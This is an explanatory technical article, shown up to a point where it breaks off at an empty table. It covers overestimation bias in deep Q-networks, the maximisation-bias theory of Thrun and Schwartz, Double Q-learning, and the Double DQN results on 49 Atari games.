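# Overestimation in deep Q-networks and sub-optimal policies: the evidence from Atari games

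## What a deep Q-network learns and what counts as overestimation

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to act by estimating how much reward each available action will eventually bring. DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2013, and a larger version in 2015 reached human-level scores on many Atari 2600 video games, learning only from the screen image and the score. DQN's estimates tend to be too high. Because it chooses actions by comparing these estimates, errors in them can make it play worse, and a DeepMind group reported in 2015 that this happens on some Atari games. A second group wrote in 2016 that the bias can leave an agent with a permanently worse policy. Testing either claim requires defining precisely what the network estimates and what "too high" means.

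### Action values and Q-learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. It finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ (in an Atari game, the change in the score) and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with a discount for delay:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

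The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in the main Atari experiments. DQN chooses an action about 15 times per second of play, so a point earned 100 steps later (just under seven seconds) is worth 0.37 of an immediate point.

The action value, or Q-value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest that any policy can achieve. An agent that knew these optimal values could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. An agent that has only estimates, $Q(s,a)$, can take the action with the highest estimate, which is called the greedy policy. Greedy play depends only on the order of the estimates. If three actions have estimates of 4.1, 4.3 and 3.8, the agent takes the second, and it would still do so if every estimate were 50 points higher.

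Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins published in 1989, improves the estimates from experience. After each step it computes a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards it. Suppose the current estimate for an action is 8, the action earns a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate rises from 8 to 8.29. The 10 in that sum is itself an estimate. Using one estimate to correct another, which researchers call bootstrapping, lets the agent learn before a game is over, but it also passes errors backwards: had the 10 been 12, the target would have been 12.88, and earlier states would have inherited part of the excess. The maximum adds an upward pull of its own, since the largest of several imperfect estimates is often one that errs on the high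 side.

Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning that its target is calculated as if the agent will play greedily from the next state on, even if it actually does something else. The agent can therefore try random moves and still learn about the greedy policy.

### How DQN trains

The original Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for that. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick out shapes. The network takes the last four frames as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needs several frames because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. It has one output per action, so a single pass yields all the action values for a state. The 2015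 version, which most later experiments copy, has three convolutional layers, a further layer of 512 units and about 1.5 million weights.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) lists the settings of that version. Training with those settings runs as follows.

1. With probability ε the agent takes a random action; otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and stays there.
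2. The emulator repeats the action for four frames and returns a reward, which DQN clips to the range from −1 to 1.
3. The agent stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, which holds the latest million.
4. Every fourth step, the algorithm draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer and adjusts the weights to bring each $Q(s,a)$ closer to its target.
5. Every 10,000 steps, it copies the network's weights into a second network, the target network, which computes the targets and stays fixed until the next copy.

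Writing $\theta^-$ for the weights of the target network, the target in step 4 is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-).$$

Double DQN, the best-known remedy for the bias, changes this one expression and leaves the rest alone.

The target network and replay buffer were added to plain Q-learning to make training more stable. Without a target network, every update to the weights would also shift the targets. The replay buffer breaks up runs of similar consecutive frames. It also weakens a feedback loop, described by Mnih and colleagues, in which the agent's current preferences shape its training data. If moving left looks best, the agent collects data mostly from the left of the screen, and if it comes to prefer moving right, the data shifts to the right. The buffer spreads training over data from many past policies, and each transition is used in about eight updates on average before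 newer ones replace it. The loop remains, because the agent's choices still determine what enters the buffer. A bad policy can therefore do harm through the data it collects as well as through the values it bootstraps from.

Clipping exists because scores differ so much in size from game to game, and it lets one learning rate serve for all of them. The price is that DQN cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Clipping also has a side effect that is very useful for studying overestimation. An agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 on every step forever would have a return of

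$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100,$$

so with $\gamma$ = 0.99 no true action value in any game can exceed 100. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use this bound to flag impossible estimates, whether above 100 or below −100, and call their appearance "soft divergence". They add that attainable values are usually far smaller. An estimate of 60 may therefore be just as wrong as one of 600, but it takes more work to show it.

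### The Atari benchmark and its scores

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that Marc Bellemare and three colleagues released in 2013. It runs dozens of Atari 2600 games through a common interface, and studies of overestimation mostly use 49 or 57 of them. An episode starts from the game's opening state and usually ends when the player loses the last life. Researchers judge the agent by its raw score, without clipping or discounting. Because DQN trains on clipped, discounted rewards, they cannot convert a given amount of overestimation into a number of lost points.

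To compare games, researchers rescale each score so that random play comes out at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On Asterix the random score is 210, the human score 8,503 and the 2015 DQN score 6,012, which gives a normalized score of 70%. On Breakout the human tester scored 31.8 points and DQN scored 401, which gives 1,327%. A few games like Breakout can dominate the average, so the median across games is also useful. Normalized scores are also sensitive to small changes when the human and random scores are close. In Double Dunk they are only 3.1 points apart, so one extra point moves the result by 32 percentage points.

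The original platform was deterministic, so the same actions from the start always produced the same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how much this could distort results. They tested an algorithm called the Brute, which uses the screen only to tell one history of play from another and repeats the best sequence of actions found so far. On Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points against DQN's 673. Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions: at each frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. With this change, the Brute fell to 148 points and DQN scored 687. The DeepMind experiments of 2015 predate sticky actions and instead varied the start of each test game, either with up to 30 idle moves or by starting from positions a human player had reached.

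Researchers must also choose which policy to score. Van Hasselt and colleagues followed the 2015 DQN work, testing the agent every million steps and keeping the best policy of the run as its result. Machado and colleagues prefer to score the agent's current performance, using the average over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. They object that the best of many noisy test results is biased upwards unless that policy is tested again, and that reporting only the best result hides collapses in performance. In Centipede, for example, one of their agents reached a high score early and then lost most of it.

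Scoring an agent by its best policy can hide lasting harm. An agent that peaks at 60 million frames and then gets worse will score well on its best policy and poorly on its last one. But when one algorithm beats another even on best-policy scores, a late collapse cannot fully explain the difference, because the weaker agent did not match the stronger one's best at any checkpoint.

### Too high compared with what?

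Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, give the definition that fits Q-learning most closely. Let $g$ be the greedy policy that follows from the current estimates. The network overestimates an action when

$$Q(s,a) > q_g(s,a),$$

that is, when the estimate exceeds the return that the agent's own greedy policy would on average obtain. "Overestimation" has this meaning from here on, except where a study uses another standard.

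The other natural standard is the optimal value. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, start from this one and write the error as $Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$. The two can disagree even about the direction of the error. Say the best possible policy would earn 10 from some state, the current greedy policy earns 6, and the network's estimate is 8. The estimate is 2 too high for the policy the agent has and 2 too low for the policy it ought to have. In general,

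$$Q - q_g = (Q - Q^*) + (Q^* - q_g).$$

The last bracket is the shortfall of the policy itself, and it can never be negative.

Under the first definition, an agent's measured overestimation rises if its play gets worse for an unrelated reason and its estimates stay the same, because the return they are compared with has dropped. Some association between overestimation and poor play is therefore built into the definition. If an Atari graph shows overestimation growing while scores fall, the bias could be causing the bad play, but the bad play could also be widening the gap between estimates and returns.

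Researchers can measure the first kind of error without knowing any true values, by letting the agent play. Nagarajan and colleagues pause training every 250,000 steps and run the agent for 125,000 steps with ε at 0.001, which is nearly greedy. For every state and action in the completed episodes, they record the network's estimate and the discounted, clipped return that followed. The overestimation is the average estimate minus the average return. Episodes stop after 30 minutes of game time, and if that cuts a game short, the network's own estimate is used for the missing part of the return. This seldom matters, because no game was cut short in 37 of the 57 games tested, and in the rest, discounting shrank the substituted estimate to less than 0.5% of its size for over 98% of the steps. They keep a little randomness partly because a strictly greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, the player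 must press "fire" to launch a new ball, and an agent that always chooses another button would never restart play.

Van Hasselt and colleagues had used a coarser version. They averaged the highest estimate in each state at regular intervals during training, then compared the final averages with a single value, the discounted return of the best policy from the run. If play had deteriorated since its peak, that return came from a better policy than the final one, and the comparison would understate the overestimation.

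Both procedures yield an average over the states the agent visits. This average cannot show whether the errors change the ranking of the actions, and the policy depends only on that ranking. For example, DQN slightly overestimates its returns in Pong but still plays optimally.

Nobody knows $Q^*$ for the Atari games, so error relative to the optimal value can't be measured on them. An estimate above the bound of 100 must exceed the optimal value, but one below it may or may not. To measure the error more precisely, researchers use toy problems. Anschel and colleagues added a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square, because they could compute its optimal values exactly.

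### What "asymptotically sub-optimal" claims

Anschel and colleagues wrote that overestimation "can cause asymptotically sub-optimal policies", crediting the finding to Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz's 1993 study of the bias and to the 2015 Atari experiments. A policy is sub-optimal if some other policy would earn more. It is asymptotically sub-optimal if the agent stays at least some fixed amount below the best available policy however long training continues. Anschel and colleagues were also claiming that overestimation can cause this lasting shortfall. Van Hasselt and colleagues are more careful in the DeepMind paper, where they use "asymptotically" to describe Thrun and Schwartz's examples and say of their own Atari results that overestimation led to poorer policies.

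One better player is enough to show that a policy is sub-optimal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human tester averaged 4,367 points, while DQN averaged zero after a full training run. But that gap is little evidence of overestimation, because the agent hardly ever finds a reward in this game and so has almost nothing to learn from.

Permanence is much harder to establish. The standard run lasts 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of continuous play and took around a week on one graphics processor in 2015. A score that has levelled off or started to fall by then suggests a lasting problem, especially if several independent runs agree. Anschel and colleagues saw this in Asterix, where DQN levelled off after about 20 million frames and then slowly got worse. In Breakout, they saw sudden drops from which the agent had usually recovered by the next test. A slow decline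 might also reverse after the run ends. DQN's settings don't push it towards a final policy either, because the step size stays constant, a tenth of the actions remain random, and new data keeps replacing old. A finite run therefore doesn't show how DQN would behave in the limit. Thrun and Schwartz could make a claim about the limit because their problem was small enough to solve on paper.

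## How a maximum over noisy estimates can favour the wrong action for good

The maximum in Q-learning's target biases the target upward, even when every estimate is right on average. Researchers call this the maximisation bias. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the size of the bias for a simple kind of noise and worked out when to expect it to stop an agent from learning the best policy. They had run into unexplained failures in their own work on robots and chess when they replaced Q-learning's table of values with a function approximator, meaning a neural network or another method that generalises from examples.

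### The size of the bias

Suppose an action leads to a state with $m$ actions, all with the same true value $q$. The estimate for each is $q$ plus an independent error drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is not DQN's exploration rate.) The maximum of the estimates is $q$ plus the largest error, which is usually positive.

To find its average, rescale each error $Y$ to $U = (Y+\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. All $m$ rescaled errors lie below $x$ with probability $x^m$, so the largest has density $m x^{m-1}$ and mean

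$$\int_0^1 x \cdot m x^{m-1}\,dx = \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

Scaling back gives an average largest error of

$$c = 2\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1} - \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The target discounts the next state's value by $\gamma$, so its expected excess is $\gamma c$. The undiscounted excess $c$ is a third of $\varepsilon$ with two actions, half with three and 89% with 18, the full set of Atari joystick moves. With one action there is no bias, because there is no choice to make.

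The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value. If the best action is better than the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, no combination of errors can make another action look better, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation tasks with small steps, because many moves lead to similarly good places, and well below it in board games, because few moves are good. An Atari agent that acts 15 times a second is probably closer to the navigation case.

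### A flipped choice

An agent chooses between two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. The risky one gives no reward and leads to a state whose actions are all worth 0. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the action the agent prefers depends on how many actions that next state has.

| Actions in the next state | True value of the risky action | Its expected target | Value of the safe action | Greedy choice |
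|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.6 | safe |
| 18 | 0 | 0.886 | 0.6 | risky |

The safe action has no bias, because its target contains no maximum. In the 18-action case, the agent gives up 0.6 every time it plays greedily. More training doesn't correct this while the errors stay the same size, because each visit to the risky action produces another target that averages 0.886.

The table applies to errors that change from visit to visit, so that the estimate settles near the average target. An approximator's errors may instead stay fixed for a long time. If they are drawn once and never change, the risky action looks better whenever the largest error exceeds 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. The probability of this is 98% with 18 actions and 48% with three.

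The bias changes the agent's choice only if it differs between actions. Suppose the safe action also led to a state with 18 worthless actions instead of ending the episode. Its estimate would rise by the same 0.886, to 1.486, and the agent would still choose it. In practice, the bias is unlikely to be exactly the same for every action, because states differ in how many of their actions are about equally good, how accurate their estimates are and how close they are to the end of the episode.

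### How the error travels backwards

The agent in the example makes one biased update, but in a longer task bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states, where each update can add more. Thrun and Schwartz studied this in a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and every action has a predictable effect. On the best path to the goal, the true values rise with each step, from 0.9801 to 0.99 to 1. They argued that the estimates must also rise along the path, because otherwise a state further from the goal can look better than a nearer one.

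If each update adds the maximum excess, a value $q$ at one step of the path becomes $\gamma(q + c)$ at the step before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.02$, the estimates going back from the goal are 1, 1.0098 and 1.0195, so they grow with distance when they should shrink. Far from the goal they approach $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.98 here. The order reverses as soon as this limit is greater than 1, and that gives the condition for failure:

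$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.0101 is enough for the maximum to favour the wrong action. With 18 actions, this corresponds to errors of about 1.1% of the goal reward.

This condition is too severe as a prediction because it assumes that all the actions in a state are equally good. The excess is largest only in that case, when no action is a mistake. The assumption is a fair approximation when the errors are much larger than the differences in value between actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, wasting one step reduces the value by about 1%, so the approximation would be fair for errors of 10% but not for errors of 1%.

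Their second condition needs only one biased update. The agent has learned every value on the path correctly except the first, $L$ steps from the goal, and that one receives the excess. The estimates stay in order only if the gap between neighbouring values is large enough to absorb it:

$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} \ge \gamma c.$$

If the discount factor $\gamma$ is low, all distant values are close to zero, and if it is high, neighbouring values are almost equal, so in both cases small errors can more easily make the agent choose the wrong action. Even with the best possible $\gamma$, a 60-step path with five actions per state requires errors below 0.0094. When the errors reach 0.025, no discount factor works for paths of 24 steps or more.

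Thrun and Schwartz then tested the idea on a simulated robot with five actions, which earned +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. They tried six kinds of function approximator. The best one, which stored examples and interpolated between them, learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above. In one of the weaker networks, values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. These results fit the theory, but a higher discount factor also lets errors of every kind propagate further, so the failure at 0.98 doesn't prove that the maximum was the cause. The learning curves also cover only 300 episodes, too few to show that the failure was permanent.

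### Errors that are not random

Assuming uniform, independent errors makes the calculation easy, but a neural network doesn't produce such errors. Its outputs share most of their weights, so an error in one action's value usually comes with related errors in the others. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that dependent errors would change the size of the bias and said the effect was hard to quantify.

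Van Hasselt and colleagues avoided the problem in their DeepMind paper by proving a minimum that requires no assumption about where the errors come from. Take a state in which all $m$ actions have the same optimal value $V$. Let the errors add up to zero across the actions, and let their mean square be $C$, which is greater than zero. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

To prove this by contradiction, let $b$ be the square root and suppose that every error is below $b$. If $n$ of the errors are zero or positive, they add up to less than $nb$. The negative errors must cancel them, so their sizes also add up to less than $nb$, and their squares to less than $n^2b^2$. All the squares together therefore total less than $nb^2 + n^2b^2 = n(n+1)b^2$. At least one error is negative, so $n$ is at most $m-1$, and the total is less than $m(m-1)b^2 = mC$. This contradicts the definition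 of $C$, by which the squares add up to exactly $mC$.

With five actions and $C = 1$, the minimum is 0.5, which occurs when four errors are +0.5 and one is −2. The minimum falls as the number of actions grows, but this does not contradict the earlier formula. The minimum applies to the most favourable arrangement of errors, which becomes more contrived with every action added. For independent random errors, the average bias rises with the number of actions.

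The theorem covers a single state where all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero. A network that undervalues every action in a state may have no upward bias there. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent will choose badly.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that overestimation can occur without randomness. They gave ten actions identical true values, which varied smoothly with the state, and fitted a separate polynomial to each action using exact values at a few sampled states. They left out a different pair of samples for each action, so the ten curves differed slightly. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. Raising the degree of the polynomials from six to nine let them pass through every sample but increased the overestimation between samples. A more flexible approximator therefore does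 not necessarily prevent overestimation, at least when it is fitted to only some of the states.

### Choosing with one set of estimates and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same estimates, with the same errors, are used both to choose the action and to value it. If an action is chosen partly because its value was overestimated, that error enters the target. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) proposed splitting the data at random into two halves, A and B, and estimating every action's value from each. The method chooses the action with the highest estimate from A, then uses the estimate from B as that action's value. Since B's errors did not affect the choice, they are as likely to be negative as positive.

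In the 18-action state of the example, this double estimator averages 0, the correct value, and the agent takes the safe action. But the method can also underestimate. Its expected value is an average of the true values of the actions that A might pick, so it can't exceed the highest of those values, and it is lower whenever A has some chance of picking an inferior action.

Underestimation can also make the agent choose the wrong action. Suppose the risky action leads to a state with two actions, worth 0.8 and 0, and the safe action is worth 0.7. The risky action is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so it is the better choice. With independent errors between −1 and 1, the estimates in set A favour the action worth 0 18% of the time, and the double estimator values the risky action at 0.99 × 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.649, so the agent wrongly chooses the safe action. Ordinary Q-learning's maximum would give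 0.863, which is too high but leads to the right decision.

Van Hasselt turned the double estimator into an algorithm, Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. After each step it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks $Q^A$, it finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value in $Q^A(s',\cdot)$ and uses the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q^B(s', a^*).$$

An update to $Q^B$ swaps the roles. Double DQN later adapted this idea to neural networks, using the target network as the second estimator.

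Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, where the right choice is clearly to walk away. The player has 170 possible bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, while walking away pays nothing. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, Q-learning with a step size of one over the number of updates valued every bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. A more slowly shrinking step size reduced this to about \$9.60. The bias was almost the same for every bet, but it still made betting look better than walking away, which ends the game and so kept its true value of zero. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much faster.

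His second test was a small grid in which each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. Even in this small problem, the size of the value error was a poor guide to the quality of the policy.

In roulette, Double Q-learning did not significantly underestimate action values, as one would expect when nearly all the actions are equally good. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, found that it did in a similar problem, with one state and actions whose rewards all averaged zero. As they raised the number of actions from 20 to 80, Q-learning's estimates moved further above zero and Double Q-learning's moved further below it. Van Hasselt's result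 for the double estimator assumes two independent sets of estimates, but Double Q-learning's two tables are not fully independent because each supplies the other's targets. This may explain the difference.

### Deliberate optimism

High estimates are sometimes useful. Many exploration methods give untried actions a high starting value or a bonus so that the agent tries them and learns their value. This optimism is greatest where the agent has the least experience, and it fades as the agent gains more.

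The maximisation bias enters through the updates, so an action can acquire it even after the agent has tried it many times. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". In the roulette test, the starting value of zero was already optimistic because every bet had a negative true value, and 100,000 rounds made the estimates worse.

An agent that explores mostly by playing greedily will often try the actions it overvalues, and van Hasselt notes that this can reduce the error. The extra visits help only if they improve the estimates over which the maximum is taken. In the example of the flipped choice, trying the risky action again does not help unless the agent also learns more about the 18 actions that follow it.

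### When the harm lasts

A Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table would eventually learn to stop playing roulette, because the errors and the bias both shrink as each entry averages over more samples. Its estimates converge to the optimal values if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Van Hasselt proved that Double Q-learning converges under similar conditions.

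This can take a long time. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analyse a problem in which the agent goes left or right and then picks one of $k$ actions, whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a step size of one over the number of visits and sufficiently even exploration, after about $N$ tries of each action the estimate for that side is on average too high by at least

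$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}} \cdot \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For 18 actions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.11 after 100 tries of each action and 0.011 after 10,000. If the worse side has noisier rewards or more actions, the agent can prefer that side for a long time. The convergence theorem proves that the bias itself vanishes, which a shrinking lower bound alone does not.

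*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay in samples, assuming a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. In the worst case, the number of samples Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within a given distance of its optimal value grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ for the best methods. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the extra factor is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Q-learning matches the better rate when there is only one action per state, and so no maximum to take, which means that the maximisation bias can slow learning greatly in a table, even though it is not permanent.

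The harm lasts only if the errors stop shrinking. This can happen with a constant step size, which DQN uses, because the weight on new samples never shrinks and their noise never averages out. In *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, Zhang and Xie (2024) proved that estimates stored in a table then keep fluctuating around a point that differs from the optimal values, and that averaging them over time doesn't remove the difference. If every state has a single best action, this offset is proportional to the step size. In *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2024) showed that it can instead be proportional to the square root of the step size when the update has a kink at the solution, as a maximum does when two actions tie for best. Cutting the step size to a hundredth would then shrink the offset only tenfold. The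 offset need not change the policy, though. If the best action leads by a clear margin and the step size is small, it will still have the highest average estimate.

The approximator is the more serious candidate for a source of lasting error. Unlike a table, a network must fit every state and action with a limited number of weights, so improving one estimate can make another worse. Thrun and Schwartz thought that approximators with bounded memory, including neural networks, would often keep some minimum error however much data they received. In the flipped choice with 18 actions, the agent returns to the safe action once $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.68. If the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as they would in a table, that takes a little over twice as many samples, but if they level off at 0.7, the agent never returns to the safe action.

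Van Hasselt and colleagues were more hopeful about the remaining error in DQN. They called its Atari tests in some ways a best case for Q-learning, because a deep network is flexible enough to make the error small and the games they used had no randomness. The theory doesn't determine how small the error becomes in practice, or whether it is uneven enough to change the agent's choices. A lasting shortfall on Atari also wouldn't prove maximisation bias, because Q-learning with an approximator can get stuck with a bad policy even when its values are not too high.

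## The Double DQN experiment on 49 Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN, a variant whose target has less upward bias, on 49 Atari games to find out whether overestimation does harm in practice. They expected Double DQN's estimates to be lower. If Double DQN also played better, they could argue that the high estimates had been harming DQN.

### One change to the target

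In DQN's target, the maximum both picks an action in the next state and supplies that action's value. Writing the two steps separately gives

$$\text{DQN:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-);\ \theta^-\big)$$

$$\text{Double DQN:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the online network, which learns at every update and chooses the agent's moves. DQN uses the target network, with its older weights $\theta^-$, both to pick the action and to estimate its value. Double DQN uses the online network to pick the action and the target network to estimate its value.

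Suppose the two networks give these estimates for the next state:

| Action | Online network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| left | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| right | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| fire | 6.0 | 5.8 |

With a reward of 1, DQN's target is 1 + 0.99 × 6.2 = 7.14. In Double DQN, the online network picks "fire", which the target network values at 5.8, so the target is 6.74.

For the same pair of networks, Double DQN's target is never higher than DQN's, because DQN uses the target network's highest action value. The two targets are equal when both networks prefer the same action, so Double DQN lowers the target only in states where the networks disagree. Just after the algorithm copies the online network's weights to the target network, the networks are identical and so are the two targets. The networks then diverge over the next 10,000 steps, as the online network receives 2,500 updates.

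The two networks are much less independent than the two tables of the original Double Q-learning, because one is a recent copy of the other and shares many of its errors. If both overestimate the value of "fire", the excess still enters the target, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues knew that the separation was incomplete, but accepted it because it left the rest of DQN intact and required no additional network. If they had added one, its extra weights might have explained a better score.

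### How they ran the comparison

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN under the conditions of the 2015 DQN work, with the same network, learning rate, replay buffer and exploration schedule, for 200 million frames per game. Because DeepMind had tuned these settings for DQN, Double DQN was at a slight disadvantage, and any improvement it showed could not be due to better tuning.

The researchers tracked the value estimates by training each algorithm with six random seeds and plotting the median run, with a band from roughly the 10th to the 90th percentile. This is the best-controlled part of the experiment because the same team ran both algorithms and changed only the target.

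The comparison of scores is less rigorous. For the standard test, the Double DQN researchers took DQN's scores from the 2015 publication. Machado and colleagues point out that those results came from a single independent trial, and in their own experiments DQN's learning varied much more than a simpler linear method's. The Double DQN scores also appear as one average per game, with no measure of the spread between runs. A modest difference in any one game could therefore be luck.

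### Estimates compared with returns

For each point on the value curves, the agent played for $T$ = 125,000 steps, or about 2.3 hours of game time, and van Hasselt and colleagues averaged its highest estimates:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a Q(S_t,a;\theta).$$

If the estimates were unbiased, the curve should end at about the average discounted return of the run's best policy.

They plotted this comparison for Alien, Space Invaders, Time Pilot and Zaxxon. In all four games, DQN's estimates ended well above its returns, while Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to its returns. The value axis goes up to only 20 for Alien and 2.5 for Time Pilot, so checking the estimates against the theoretical limit of 100 would not have revealed the bias in any of these games.

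A gap between estimates and returns can close because the estimates fall or because the returns rise. Double DQN often achieved higher returns than DQN, so its policies had improved as well as its estimates.

Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts, although they show value curves for only six. In Pong, the bias could have lowered DQN's score only slightly, because its published score of 18.9 was close to the perfect 21 that Double DQN reached.

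### Asterix and Wizard of Wor

In the remaining two games with value curves, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates rose so far that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale. The axis labels run from 5 to 80 for Asterix and from 1 to 100 for Wizard of Wor. DQN's scores in both games fell as its estimates climbed. Double DQN's estimates and scores were much steadier.

The graphs for these two games do not include the actual returns, so they are only indirect evidence of overestimation. The inference is still fairly safe, because the estimates could only have been accurate if the discounted, clipped return climbed steeply while the game score fell. That could happen if, for example, the agent began to collect many small rewards early and missed the few large ones, but it is an unlikely explanation for both games.

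DQN often gets worse late in training in other games too. Machado and colleagues found that its score at 200 million frames was the highest of their four checkpoints in only 35 of 60 games. They did not compare these declines with the value estimates, so the declines alone do not show that overestimation was the cause. Asterix and Wizard of Wor are informative because DQN's scores fell while Double DQN, trained the same way, stayed stable.

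### Scores from the standard starts

In the standard test, each episode began with up to 30 idle moves and lasted at most five minutes. The agent made 5% of its moves at random, and its score on each game was the average over 100 episodes. Across the 49 games, Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score from DQN's 93.5% to 114.7%, and the mean from 241% to 330%.

The changes in individual games varied enormously:

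| Game | DQN score | Double DQN score | DQN, normalised | Double DQN, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 | 70% | 180% |
| Road Runner | 18,257 | 48,377 | 233% | 617% |
| Double Dunk | −18.1 | −6.3 | 17% | 397% |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 | 67% | 111% |
| Breakout | 401 | 375 | 1,327% | 1,240% |
| Centipede | 8,309 | 4,139 | 63% | 21% |
| Venture | 380 | 93 | 32% | 8% |

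The percentage gain in Double Dunk is huge, although the score improved by only 11.8 points, because the human and random scores are close in that game. The gains in Asterix and Road Runner don't depend on the normalisation in this way, since the raw scores more than doubled.

In the raw scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list for all 49 games, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 and lower in 18. The two tied in Montezuma's Revenge, where neither scored a point. If each algorithm were equally likely to win any game, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence that Double DQN plays better in general.

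The sizes of the changes are more favourable to Double DQN. It at least doubled DQN's normalised score in eight games and lost at least half of that score in five. In three of those five (Asteroids, Gravitar and Private Eye), DQN had scored below 8%, so the serious losses were in Centipede and Venture.

The median score rose by 21 percentage points, but this overstates the change in a typical game. The median is the 25th-highest of the 49 scores, which was in Fishing Derby for DQN and in Tutankham for Double DQN. The median of the changes in individual games was a gain of only 6 points. The mean is even less representative, because Video Pinball accounts for 60% of its increase.

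These scores also come from the best of about 50 evaluations in each run, which seems to have mattered a great deal in Asterix. The labels on the graph of scores during training stop at 6,000, so Double DQN's 15,150 probably came from an exceptionally good policy. DQN's scores were selected in the same way, so the gain in Asterix means that Double DQN reached a higher peak, in addition to avoiding the decline that the graphs show.

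### Scores from human starts

The emulator was deterministic, so an agent could do well in the standard test by memorising sequences of moves. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which started each game from 100 different positions taken from a human expert's play. Each run lasted up to 30 minutes, including the time the human had already played, and only the points the agent scored counted.

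The test and DQN's results in the Double DQN experiment both came from *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015). DQN did badly, scoring lower than random play in Asterix, Double Dunk, Wizard of Wor and other games.

| Agent | Median normalised score | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|
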